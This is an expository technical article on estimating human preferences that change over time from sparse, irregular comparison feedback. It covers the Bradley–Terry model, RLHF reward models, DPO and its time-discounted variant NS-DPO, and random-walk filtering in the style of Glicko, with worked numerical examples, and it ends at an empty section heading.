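# Estimating drifting human preferences from sparse, irregular feedback

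## Preference feedback and what it means for a preference to drift

Preference estimation is the statistical problem of inferring what people want from the choices they make. Psychologists, economists and sports statisticians have worked on it for about a century. Artificial intelligence developers now also use it, because they train large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) partly on human judgements of the models' answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers fit a statistical model to the comparisons, and the language model is then trained further to produce answers that the fitted model scores highly.

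A user who liked short answers in January may want long ones in May, but the standard method treats a preference as fixed and uses more data to estimate it more precisely. Tracking such a change would be fairly easy if every user gave plenty of feedback at regular intervals, but it is much harder when someone rates a handful of answers one week and then none for two months.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

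A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two options is better. Examiners use comparisons to rank essays because people are better at relative than at absolute judgement, a claim that *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) repeats from the literature on marking. In RLHF, a rater likewise sees a prompt and two answers, and picks one.

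The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each option $a$ has a number $u_a$, its utility, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ depends on the difference between their utilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(u_a - u_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ equal $u_a - u_b$. When the difference is 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing $a$ rises to about 75% at a difference of 1.1 and 90% at 2.2. Adding the same constant to both utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between utilities. If a user switches from preferring concise answers to preferring detailed ones, we therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the user came to like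 detail more or brevity less.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a random-utility account, which explains why a person with a definite preference may still answer partly at random. On each occasion the person perceives every option's utility plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking each option is exactly the one given by Bradley–Terry. The spread of the disturbances sets the unit in which the model measures utility. If someone starts answering more carelessly, their measured preference therefore shrinks towards zero, as it would if they were drifting towards indifference, but this kind of carelessness cannot reverse it.

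The standard utilities in the Bradley–Terry model are *stationary*, meaning they do not change over time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call them static and treat time-varying utilities, $u_a(t)$, as an extension. RLHF's assumption of stationarity comes from using these standard utilities, before any neural network is introduced.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

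A chatbot can produce endless different answers, so nobody can estimate a separate utility for each. Developers fit a reward model instead, a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training then minimises

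$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^{+}) - r(x_k, y_k^{-})\big),$$

where $y_k^{+}$ is the answer that the rater chose in comparison $k$ and $y_k^{-}$ the one that the rater turned down. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward in place of the utility.

Neither the reward function nor the sum includes a date, so a comparison from two years ago counts exactly as much as one from this morning. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimator for independent samples that all come from one true reward function, which is the standard set-up. The function also doesn't depend on who gave the feedback. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out that training a single reward model on pooled data assumes preferences are stable enough, and similar enough across people,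 for one global objective. When that assumption fails, the fit still converges, but to an average over people and dates that may not match anyone's preferences at any time.

Developers then use the reward model to adjust the language model, or policy, $\pi$, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage.

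Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For any reward function, the penalised problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

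$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. Substituting that difference into the loss above leaves an expression in $\pi$ alone, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

DPO does not account for when each comparison was made. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that its implicit reward does not change with time, so a real change in preferences looks like label noise in the data. They propose a training loss that gives less weight to older comparisons.

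### A preference with a person and a date

To let a preference move, write it as a function of who holds it and when. For a choice between a concise and a detailed answer, let

$$\theta_i(t) = u_i(\text{concise}, t) - u_i(\text{detailed}, t)$$

be the log-odds that person $i$ prefers the concise one at time $t$. The curve $\theta_i(t)$ is that person's *preference trajectory*. Under stationarity it is a horizontal line. If everyone also shares one preference, as in an ordinary reward model, all the lines coincide.

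Published models often include only one of the two indices, person and time. Son and colleagues write the reward as $r(x,a,t)$, which depends on the date but not the person, so it describes how the preferences of a whole population change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that tailors review summaries to individual users, and it includes both indices. Its list of weights $\mathbf{w}_{u,t}$ records how much user $u$ cares about each aspect at time $t$.

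*Drift* means any change in the underlying trajectory, whether slow or sudden. Analysts can't observe the trajectory directly. They see only a series of choices, and the share of choices going one way can change for at least three reasons other than drift.

*Response noise* is the variation in a person's answers when the underlying preference has not changed. Someone with a fixed 80% chance of choosing the concise answer will make the same choice on two occasions with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Disagreement on nearly a third of the repeats is therefore compatible with no drift.

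Context can change too. The same person may want brevity on a phone and detail at a desk, and if that person takes a desk job, the share of concise choices falls even though neither preference has changed. The rater's own condition is also part of the context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the reward as $r(x,y \mid s)$, where $s$ is a state such as strain or fatigue, and show that the training data then reflect an average over states. If the effects of these states are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as extra noise and average out in a large dataset. If one state becomes more common for months, averaging does not remove its effect. They propose this as a hypothesis to test and do not measure the effect.

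Whether a change looks like context or drift depends partly on what was recorded. If the data include the device, an analyst can attribute a difference between phone and desk to context; otherwise, the analyst sees only a preference that moved. New information makes context and drift even harder to tell apart. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which eight participants rated chatbot conversations straight away and again after a related later event, such as a booking. Some ratings changed, and the changes in trust ratings were mostly downward. Those participants had checked the answers against other sources or gone back over their options, so their standards may have stayed the same.

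Overall preferences can also appear to drift because different people are answering. Suppose one group of users chooses concise answers 80% of the time and another 30%, and nobody ever changes. If the first group's share of the feedback falls from 70% to 30%, the overall rate of concise choices falls from 65% to 45%. Son and colleagues count a change in the queried audience as a cause of preference drift, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to serve the current users. But such a change doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and separating the two requires following the same individuals. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare AI models. It finds that returning voters become harsher over time and that later newcomers are harsher than earlier ones.

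### How little one comparison tells

A yes-or-no choice carries little information, and the amount has a ceiling. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing the concise answer, $p = \sigma(\theta)$ the corresponding probability, and $y$ the outcome, 1 for concise and 0 for detailed. The log-likelihood of one comparison is $y\theta - \log(1+e^{\theta})$. Its curvature, which statisticians call the Fisher information, measures how sharply the outcome pins down $\theta$, and it equals

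$$I(\theta) = p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With $n$ comparisons it is therefore at best $2/\sqrt{n}$. Sixteen comparisons give a standard error of about 0.5, and 64 give 0.25. If a user is truly indifferent between two options, 16 comparisons leave a plausible range of about 27% to 73% for the probability that they choose the first, and 64 comparisons narrow it to 38% to 62%.

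Comparisons are most informative when the two options are evenly matched. When a user chooses one option 90% of the time, each comparison carries only 0.09 units of information, and matching the precision of an even pair takes nearly three times as many comparisons. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such uneven pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a novice, from which we learn little about either player.

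Measuring a change in preference takes more comparisons than measuring a single preference to the same precision. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that of each estimate, so two batches of 16 comparisons measure a change with a standard error of about 0.7. A move from indifference to choosing one option 80% of the time is only two standard errors.

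Feedback is *sparse* here when each person supplies too few judgements for their trajectory to be estimated from those judgements alone. (In the Bradley–Terry literature, the word usually describes a large set of options of which few pairs are ever compared.) Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 sets of marking data, which found that about ten comparisons per item generally produce a reliable scale. But an essay doesn't change while it is being judged, so all the judgements can go into one scale. A user whose preferences drift would have to supply roughly that many new comparisons per item at every date of interest.

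With very few comparisons, the plain estimate can be infinite. If a user picks the concise answer three times out of three, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ grows. Fang and colleagues describe two standard fixes, a penalty on large values and a prior distribution. A prior based on other people's data moves the estimate for one person towards the population average, and moves it further the fewer comparisons that person has made. This effect is called *shrinkage*.

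*Irregular* feedback arrives at uneven intervals that differ between people. Two consecutive judgements may be four days apart or two months apart, and a preference has far more time to change over two months. A method that only counts rounds of feedback treats both gaps the same.

### Twenty-four comparisons

Imagine one user who compares a concise with a detailed answer on six days over four months.

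| Day | Comparisons | Concise preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 70 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 74 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The user chose the concise answer 9 times out of 12 in the first three sessions ($\hat\theta = 1.1$) and 3 times out of 12 in the last three ($\hat\theta = -1.1$). Pooling the sessions gives 12 out of 24, so a stationary model estimates indifference, $\hat\theta = 0$, with a standard error of 0.41. That estimate looks reasonable but describes neither period.

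Each half has a standard error of about 0.67, so the standard error of the 2.2 difference between them is 0.94. If the 12 concise choices fell at random among the 24 comparisons, a split at least as lopsided as nine and three would occur about 4% of the time. This suggests a real change, but the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure implies, because anyone looking at the table would put the dividing line where the answers seem to turn. No single session is conclusive. For example, the estimate from the three out of four on day 0 has a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the estimate itself.

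How to use these data depends on the date of interest. An estimate of a past preference, such as the one on day 40, can use feedback from before and after that date, but the nearest session is four weeks away in either direction. The user's preference may have changed overnight on day 13 or shifted evenly across the whole gap.

An estimate of the *present* preference, on day 120, can use only evidence from that day and earlier. The five comparisons made that day are the most relevant but far too few. Adding older sessions makes the estimate more precise, but those sessions may be out of date. Estimates of the present also tend to lag behind the true preference. In a simulation in *PREFER*, the researchers changed the true preference themselves, and the estimates lagged because feedback came only after each interaction.

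*Forecasting* has no data from the date in question, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed pattern of change. For day 150, a straight line through the averages of the two halves predicts that the user will choose the concise answer about 7% of the time. If the preference has settled at its later level, the figure is 25%. If the second half was a passing phase, the figure could climb back towards 75%. A developer who fits a model to today's preferences and serves it unchanged for a year is implicitly forecasting that those preferences won't change.

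Twenty-four answers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, so every method needs further assumptions or data, which differ across six approaches. Discounting multiplies the weight of each judgement by a number below one for every unit of its age, on the assumption that recent answers are the best guide to the present. Random-path models treat the preference as changing in small, unpredictable steps, so judgements further apart in time provide less information about each other. Mixed models divide each person's trajectory into a trend common to the population and a personal departure from it. Functional data analysis uses data from many people to estimate the typical shapes of whole trajectories, then fits those shapes to a single user's few points. Change-point methods treat the preference as constant except for occasional jumps, and estimate when those jumps happened.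 The sixth approach goes beyond comparisons and infers a changed preference from what the user writes in conversation.

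## Giving old feedback less weight

A user's preferences may change overnight, drift over a season or swing back and forth, and nobody knows in advance which will happen. A method built around one of these patterns does badly when another occurs. Discounting requires a weaker assumption, that there is a limit on how far preferences have moved in total. The furthest a preference can have moved since last year is at least as far as it can have moved since yesterday, so in the worst case an old answer is never a better guide than a new one. The natural response is to trust recent answers more, which adds only one number to the training loss.

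In a plain-language summary of their work, Son and colleagues give the example of asking how well language models solve mathematics problems. A good answer from 2020 would have been badly out of date by 2025. In this case the facts changed, perhaps more than anyone's taste, but old comparisons mislead a model either way.

### From DPO to NS-DPO

Son and colleagues call their method Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimisation (NS-DPO). It starts from the Bradley–Terry model with a dated reward, $r(x,y,t)$. The developer wants the reward at the present step $T$, but the comparisons come from earlier steps $t_k$. NS-DPO fits the present reward to all of them, as if people had made every comparison today, and multiplies each one's contribution to the loss by a power of the discount factor $\gamma$:

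$$\mathcal{L}(r_T) = -\sum_k \gamma^{\,T-t_k-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k,y_k^{+},T) - r(x_k,y_k^{-},T)\big).$$

Comparisons from the latest training step, $T-1$, have weight 1. Those from the step before have weight $\gamma$, then $\gamma^2$, and so on.

The same substitution as in ordinary DPO then turns this into a loss for the present policy, $\pi_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_T) = -\sum_k \gamma^{\,T-t_k-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_T(y_k^{+}|x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^{+}|x_k)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_T(y_k^{-}|x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^{-}|x_k)}\right).$$

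As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO. Training takes the same amount of compute as ordinary DPO. The discount scales each comparison's gradient without changing its direction, so a comparison from two years ago still pushes the model towards the answer its rater chose, but more weakly.

### Windows, restarts and bandits

The idea of forgetting at a controlled rate comes from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only the outcome of that pick. In a *dueling* bandit, the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. Researchers score the learner by its regret, the reward it loses relative to a benchmark. With fixed preferences, the benchmark is the single best option. *ANACONDA* (2022) shows that when preferences drift, this benchmark can miss a learner's failure to adapt. If option 1 is best for the first half of the rounds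 and option 2 for the second half, a learner that never switches is wrong half the time, but no other fixed option would have done better. *Dynamic regret* therefore compares the learner in each round with the best option for that round.

Bandit researchers have two main alternatives to discounting. A sliding window keeps the last $w$ steps at full weight and drops everything older. With restarts, the learner discards all its data at intervals and begins again. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) gives a reason why restarts can work despite the lost data. Over a short enough block, a drifting problem is nearly a fixed one, so the learner can treat the remaining movement as a small error in a stationary model. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies preferences that stay constant for stretches of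 unknown length. One of its algorithms resets itself without being given the number of stretches, and two others check a window of recent results for signs of a change.

Restarting a language model takes far more computation than restarting a bandit with ten options. *RAIE* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems built on language models, says that regular full retraining requires too many resources to be practical and can also disrupt what the model has learned about preferences that haven't changed. Discounting lets old comparisons keep some influence, which avoids the abrupt loss of information in a restart.

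Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm for $K$ options over $T$ rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret grows as $\sqrt{SKT}$ if preferences switch $S$ times, or as $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ if they vary continuously by a total of $V$. The average regret per round therefore falls as $T$ grows, provided that $S$ and $V$ grow more slowly than $T$. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives a general way to extend such guarantees to comparisons between options on a continuous scale.

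However, a bandit learner chooses what to ask next and can retest an option when a change seems likely, whereas NS-DPO learns *offline* from an existing dataset.

### How fast to forget

The theory of NS-DPO covers a simplified policy with $d$ parameters, whose ideal values at step $t$ form a vector $\theta_t^*$. It caps the total movement of that vector with a *variation budget*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1}^* - \theta_t^* \rVert_2 \le B_T.$$

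The change this budget allows may happen in one jump or in many small steps. If the preference moves away and then comes back, both moves count against the budget.

Whatever the pattern, the estimate of the present preference has two sources of error. They are easiest to see for a single choice between concise and detailed answers. Let $z_k$ be 1 if the user picked the concise answer in comparison $k$ and 0 otherwise, $p_t$ the true probability of that choice at time $t$, and $w_k$ the weight. The weighted share $\hat p_T$ then misses the present probability by

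$$\hat p_T - p_T = \frac{\sum_k w_k (z_k - p_{t_k})}{\sum_k w_k} + \frac{\sum_k w_k (p_{t_k} - p_T)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The first term is the *learning error*, which comes from having few, noisy answers. The second is the *tracking error*, which comes from using answers about a preference that has since moved. Stronger discounting generally reduces tracking error and increases learning error. Son and colleagues make the same split in the gradient of their loss, bound each part, and recommend

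$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{B_T}{d\,T}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The more the preference moves per step on average, the faster the method should forget.

With this choice, the regret (here the gap in expected present reward between the best policy and the trained one) is at most of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms. For fixed rewards, standard methods achieve a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the regret bound therefore takes four times as much data when preferences are fixed and sixteen times as much when they may drift. The parameter error still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, but giving old data less weight multiplies the regret bound by a factor that grows as $n^{1/4}$. The resulting rate matches that of a method designed for noisy labels, though Son and colleagues describe it more broadly as matching that of other stationary approaches.

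The $n^{-1/4}$ rate holds only if the budget $B_T$ stays constant as data accumulate. If preferences instead keep moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound grows as $n^{1/4}$, so it guarantees nothing. This makes sense, because when someone's preferences never stop changing, only their recent answers are informative, however long their history.

### Experiments with simulated drift

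Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all their experiments. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks consistently with current preferences. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The first experiment, which involves no language model, uses an eight-part parameter that stays fixed for 33 steps, rotates by 90 degrees over the next 33, then stays fixed until step 100, with 20 comparisons at every step. Ordinary DPO predicted preferences at step 101 least accurately. NS-DPO and a sliding-window version of DPO reached similar final accuracy, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps. The window worked best at 33 steps, roughly the length of the last steady stretch, and did worse when it reached back into the rotation. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97 (the recommended formula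 gives about 0.94 here). The amount of data partly explains this, since even at 0.5 the last three steps supply 60 comparisons at substantial weight.

For the other three experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chatbot model from 2023. One experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from different countries. The simulated population gave American answers for the first third of the 100 steps, shifted gradually over the middle third, and gave German, Japanese or Brazilian answers for the last third. The experiment included only answers whose popularity differed by at least 0.2 between the United States and the other country. NS-DPO stayed above 60% accuracy, while methods that ignore dates fell to around 55%.

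They also tried writing the time step into each prompt, leaving the language model to learn how preferences depend on it. This did not meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO, possibly because the test questions carried a step that had never appeared in training. The model would have had to extrapolate the trend from the labels.

Another experiment simulated a sudden change by switching between two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, which often rank the same answers differently. PairRM labelled the comparisons before step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labelled the rest of the 10,000 training comparisons and the test set. The share of training pairs that the two models ranked differently varied from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when this share was 70% or less, and also when there was no change. When the share was high and the change came late, DPO learned the old preference. NS-DPO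 led by up to 20 percentage points across this experiment and the next.

Much of that lead comes from whether old or new labels carry more weight. After a change at step 81, only 20 of the 100 steps have new labels, so DPO trains on four old labels for every new one. With the factor of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used, those 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so the new labels outweigh the old ones.

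In the last experiment, preferences shifted from helpfulness to harmlessness on requests for which a helpful answer can be unsafe. ArmoRM scores helpfulness and safety separately. In the gradual version, the labels followed the helpfulness score for the first third of the steps, moved steadily towards the safety score over the middle third, and followed the safety score in the last third. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than ten points, although its accuracy depended on the factor used.

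In the sudden version, they set the factor from the date of the change, $t_{\text{cp}}$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\text{cp}}}.$$

This gives a discount factor of 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Both factors cut the weight of every comparison from before the change to less than 1%. A developer who knew the date of the change could delete the older data instead, but one who didn't would first have to estimate it. The result therefore shows that discounting works with a well-chosen factor, but not how to choose one.

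### One user with sparse feedback

The guarantee for NS-DPO assumes a minimum number of comparisons at every time step. This assumption makes up for knowing nothing about the pattern of drift, but a user who disappears for two months violates it. Without the assumption, one factor in the proof can be as large as $\gamma^{-(T-1)}$ when all the data come from the oldest step. With $\gamma = 0.97$ per day over 120 days, that is about 39, compared with less than 4 when the same number of comparisons arrives each day.

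The recommended formula is also hard to apply because it needs the budget $B_T$, which the theory treats as known. For the user with 24 comparisons over four months, the estimated log-odds fell by 2.2. Using that as the budget, with one parameter and 120 daily steps, gives a factor of 0.86 a day, or 0.36 a week. Using weekly steps instead gives 0.64 a week. The weekly factors differ because the theory ties the amount of data to the number of steps, and there is no natural step length for someone who answers on six scattered days.

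The loss itself can handle uneven gaps if age is measured in calendar time. Suppose the developer multiplies each answer's weight by 0.97 per day, which halves it every 23 days. On day 120, that day's five comparisons have weight 1, those from days 70 and 74 have weights of about 0.22 and 0.25, and those from the first two weeks have weights below 0.04. Concise choices then make up 25% of the weighted total, compared with 50% without discounting.

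To see how much evidence lies behind that figure, survey statisticians use the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

Here it is about 9, and the last session carries 72% of the weight. The result depends heavily on the factor:

| Daily factor | Estimated concise share | Effective comparisons | Weight on the last session |
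|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 50% | 24 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 39% | 19 | 38% |
| 0.97 | 25% | 9 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 5 | 99% |

Suppose the user's true probability of choosing the concise answer was 75% in the first two weeks and 25% from day 70 onwards. Without discounting, the tracking error is 25 percentage points and the typical learning error is about 9. With a discount factor of 0.97, the tracking error falls to less than 3 points and the learning error rises to 14. The total error is smaller, but the plausible range for the current probability still runs from about 7% to 60%. If the preference had never changed, discounting would have increased the learning error with no tracking error to reduce.

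Long gaps in feedback are a harder problem. If the user gives no feedback for the next two months, every weight shrinks by the same proportion, so on day 180 the estimated share is still 25% and the effective sample is still 9. The calculated precision is unchanged, although the preference has had 60 more days to drift. Adding a prior would move the estimate back towards the prior as the total weight falls, at a speed that depends on the prior's strength. With a 30-day window the failure is easier to see, because the window contains five comparisons on day 120 and none by day 151.

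Discounting therefore works better for a large population than for a single user who gives feedback occasionally. In the PairRM-to-ArmoRM experiment, with about 100 comparisons at each step, a factor of 0.95 leaves an effective sample of roughly 3,900 comparisons.

### Weighting by something other than age

Later methods mostly change what determines the weight. *SPRInG* (2026), a method for personalising a language model period by period, selects data by novelty. It compares how likely each new interaction is under the general model and under the version already adapted to the user, then updates on the highest-scoring interactions. The adapted version carries over from the previous period, so stable preferences don't fade merely because they are old. The method aims to distinguish real drift from noise, but a careless answer can also look novel, and a handful of answers per period provides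 little evidence for telling them apart.

A system could also weight feedback by its reliability. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard algorithm that treats all feedback as equally reliable can incur more regret than necessary. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) guards against shifts between the training data and the users a model will serve, without using dates. This protects against changes that nobody has observed yet, but it does not use recent answers to estimate which way a preference has changed.

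*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies temporal decay within a single conversation, where an earlier statement may contradict the user's current situation. It varies the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference policy. That penalty also matters for NS-DPO, because old preferences can return through the reference policy even when the discounted loss gives them no weight. Son and colleagues made their reference policy by training the model on the dataset's preferred answers without discounting the old ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that DPO strongly reinforces stances that agree with this earlier training stage and only partly shifts a model towards stances that go against it.

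Some old feedback should keep its weight. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, points out that a newly preferred answer may violate older safety assumptions, and treats weighting new data against old as a decision about which values to preserve. NS-DPO would have followed a drift from harmlessness to helpfulness as readily as the reverse. A developer could discount old feedback on safety and style at different rates, though this wouldn't settle whose preferences the system should serve.

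A developer with many users could choose the discount factor from data by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts each user's next session from the earlier ones. This requires dated feedback from the same people over months, but *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly provide static snapshots. Real answers show some sign that age matters. In three of four settings in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models trained on individual participants' choices became less accurate for some people as more queries passed since training.

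## Modelling a preference as a random path through time

With discounting, a developer has to pick the discount factor, and the calculated precision of an estimate does not change during two months without feedback. A model of how preferences move addresses both problems. The distance a preference typically moves in a month determines how much weight a month-old answer should get and how much less certain we should be after a month without answers.

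Glickman's thesis *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (1993) proposes a compromise for chess ratings between using only the latest games and pooling all of them. Glickman says that ideally the data should determine how much weight old results get.

### The random walk

The simplest model of motion is a random walk. Between two dates, a person's log-odds $\theta$ change by a random amount with mean zero and a variance proportional to the time between them:

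$$\theta(t+\Delta) = \theta(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\; q\Delta).$$

The constant $q$ is the variance added per day. At $q = 0.01$, the typical movement (one standard deviation) is 0.1 in a day, 1 in 100 days and 1.9 in a year. For someone who starts out indifferent between concise and detailed answers, a movement of 1 changes the probability of choosing the concise one from 50% to 73% or 27%, depending on the direction.

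Glickman calls a rule of this kind the system equation and combines it with an observation equation, which gives the probability of each answer at a given $\theta$. Here the observation equation is the Bradley–Terry formula. Statisticians call the combination a *state-space model*.

The random walk also implies a discount factor. If answers arrive steadily and supply $J$ units of Fisher information per day, the variance $V$ of the estimate rises by $q$ a day through drift and falls by about $V^2J$ a day through new answers. It settles at $V = \sqrt{q/J}$, where the two balance. Each day's answers then make up a share $VJ = \sqrt{qJ}$ of the estimate, and the weight of older answers is multiplied by about $e^{-\sqrt{qJ}}$ per day.

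The user with 24 answers over 120 days supplies at most 0.05 units a day. With $q = 0.01$, the implied discount factor is 0.978, close to the 0.97 tried earlier. A user who drifts at the same speed but gives ten answers a day should have a factor of about 0.85, because having many recent answers reduces the need to rely on old ones. Therefore, no single discount factor suits users who answer at very different rates, even if their preferences move equally fast.

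### Glicko and the predict-then-update cycle

Chess organisations have long used the Elo system, which changes a player's rating after each game by a constant times the difference between the result and its predicted probability. The constant is the same for someone who played yesterday and someone who has just returned after ten years. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, describes Elo's fundamental weakness as treating all ratings as equally precise.

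The Glicko system, which Glickman developed, therefore keeps a second number for each player, the rating deviation (RD). This is the standard deviation of the rating. Glicko divides time into periods and assumes that skill is constant within each one. From one period to the next, the deviation grows according to

$$\text{RD}_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\text{RD}^2 + c^2},$$

with a cap at 350, as *glicko boost*, a description of a later version, recounts. This is the random walk again, with $c^2$ as the variance added per period. One unit of log-odds is about 174 rating points, so the cap corresponds to a standard deviation of 2, which is close to complete ignorance about a preference.

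Exact calculations for this kind of model were too slow for tens of thousands of players. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) replaced them with a simple approximation that needs only one pass over the data.

The underlying procedure is a *filter*, which estimates the present from past data by alternating between two steps. Let $m$ be the current estimate of the log-odds and $V$ its variance. The *prediction* step covers the time since the last session. It leaves $m$ alone and adds $q\Delta$ to $V$. The *update* step uses the new answers. If the user picks the concise answer $c$ times out of $n$, and $p = \sigma(m)$ is the predicted probability, then approximately

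$$V' = \frac{1}{1/V + n\,p(1-p)}, \qquad m' = m + V'\,(c - np).$$

The term $c - np$ is the surprise, as in Elo, but the variance $V'$ replaces Elo's constant, so a surprising answer moves the estimate further when the estimate is less certain.

### Across the 58-day gap

We assume $q = 0.01$ a day for the user from the earlier example. Before any answers, we set $m = 0$ and $V = 1$, which allows the probability of choosing the concise answer to range from about 12% to 88%.

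| Day | Concise preferred | Variance before session | Variance after | Log-odds after | Estimated concise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 12 | 2 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 68% |
| 70 | 1 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 74 | 1 of 3 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 43% |
| 120 | 1 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | −0.75 | 32% |

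On day 12, the filter predicts 2.07 concise choices out of three and the user makes two, so the estimate hardly changes, but the variance falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The plausible range for the concise share is now 42% to 87%.

The user gives no answers for the next 58 days, which adds 0.58 to the variance and brings it to 0.90. The estimate stays at 68%, but the range widens to between 25% and 93%. On day 70, the filter predicts 2.74 concise choices out of four, and the user makes one. The surprise is $-1.74$ and the updated variance is 0.51, so the log-odds fall by 0.88, from 0.77 to $-0.11$, and the estimated share falls to 47%. If the same four answers had come on day 13, the log-odds would have fallen by only 0.45, and the estimated share would have been 58%.

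By day 120 the filter's estimate is 32%, with a range of 12% to 62%. Discounting by 0.97 a day gave 25% and a range of 7% to 60%, so the two methods roughly agree while answers are coming in. But if the user is then silent until day 180, the filter's range widens to 6% to 77%, while the discounted estimate keeps its old precision. A developer could use the widening range to decide when to ask the user again or when a stored reward is too old to trust.

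A *smoother* estimates past preferences by adding a backward pass through the data, so that later answers can revise earlier estimates. It lowers the day-12 estimate from 68% to about 58% and puts day 40 at 49%, with a range of 24% to 75%. Under a random walk, a change is equally likely at any time, so the smoothed path crosses the gap in a straight line. If the user changed their mind overnight on day 13, that line is wrong for most of the gap.

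### Exact dates instead of periods

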